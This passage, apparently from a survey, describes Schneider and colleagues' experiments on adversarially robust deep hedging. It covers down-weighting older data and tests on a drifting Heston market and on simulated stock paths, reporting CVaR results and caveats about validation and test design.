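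Schneider and colleagues also give older data less weight before training, which makes the sample more relevant but effectively smaller. For example, if half of 100 paths get a weight of 1.5% each and the other half 0.5% each, the sample is equivalent to 80 equally weighted paths. They prove that a large enough ball contains the next period's market with high probability, which limits the hedger's expected loss. The proof requires a bound on how much the market can change from one period to the next, which has to be estimated or assumed. They chose the budgets in their experiments by validation.

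One experiment used a Heston market whose price trend and long-run variance changed steadily over eight blocks. Schneider and colleagues trained the hedgers on the first five blocks, chose the budgets on the sixth, and tested the hedgers on the last two. The table shows the CVaR of the loss in the final block (lower is better), with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Training | Equal weights | More weight on recent data |
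|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.99 ± 0.24 | 8.71 ± 0.25 |
| Changed probabilities | 8.13 ± 0.25 | 7.92 ± 0.31 |
| Moved paths | 7.81 ± 0.40 | 7.77 ± 0.23 |
| Both | 7.27 ± 0.19 | 7.22 ± 0.19 |

With equal weights, training against the combined attack reduced the tail loss by 19% and worsened the average result by only 0.04. This is a good grade 3 result because the test parameters lay beyond the training range. However, the budgets came from a block that had already moved in the same direction as the test, and a real market might reverse. Weighting recent data more heavily made little difference once both attacks were used.

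The other experiment started from real stock prices. Schneider and colleagues used the same five companies as He and colleagues and fitted separate models to 2008–2019 for training, 2020–2023 for validation and 2024–2025 for testing. They then simulated paths from each model, so the hedgers were tested on simulated prices rather than the actual prices of 2024 and 2025. The test market had parameters from those years but used the same kind of model as in training, so this falls short of a grade 5 test.

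The ten comparisons covered each stock with fixed and with varied training parameters. Training against the combined attack gave a lower test risk than ordinary training in six, the same risk in three and a higher risk in one. It also did better in all ten than training against changed probabilities alone or moved paths alone, so both of these did worse than ordinary training in the four cases where the combined attack failed to beat it. The training and validation years contained deeper price falls than the test years, so the adversarially trained hedgers may have been protecting against losses that hardly occurred in the test.
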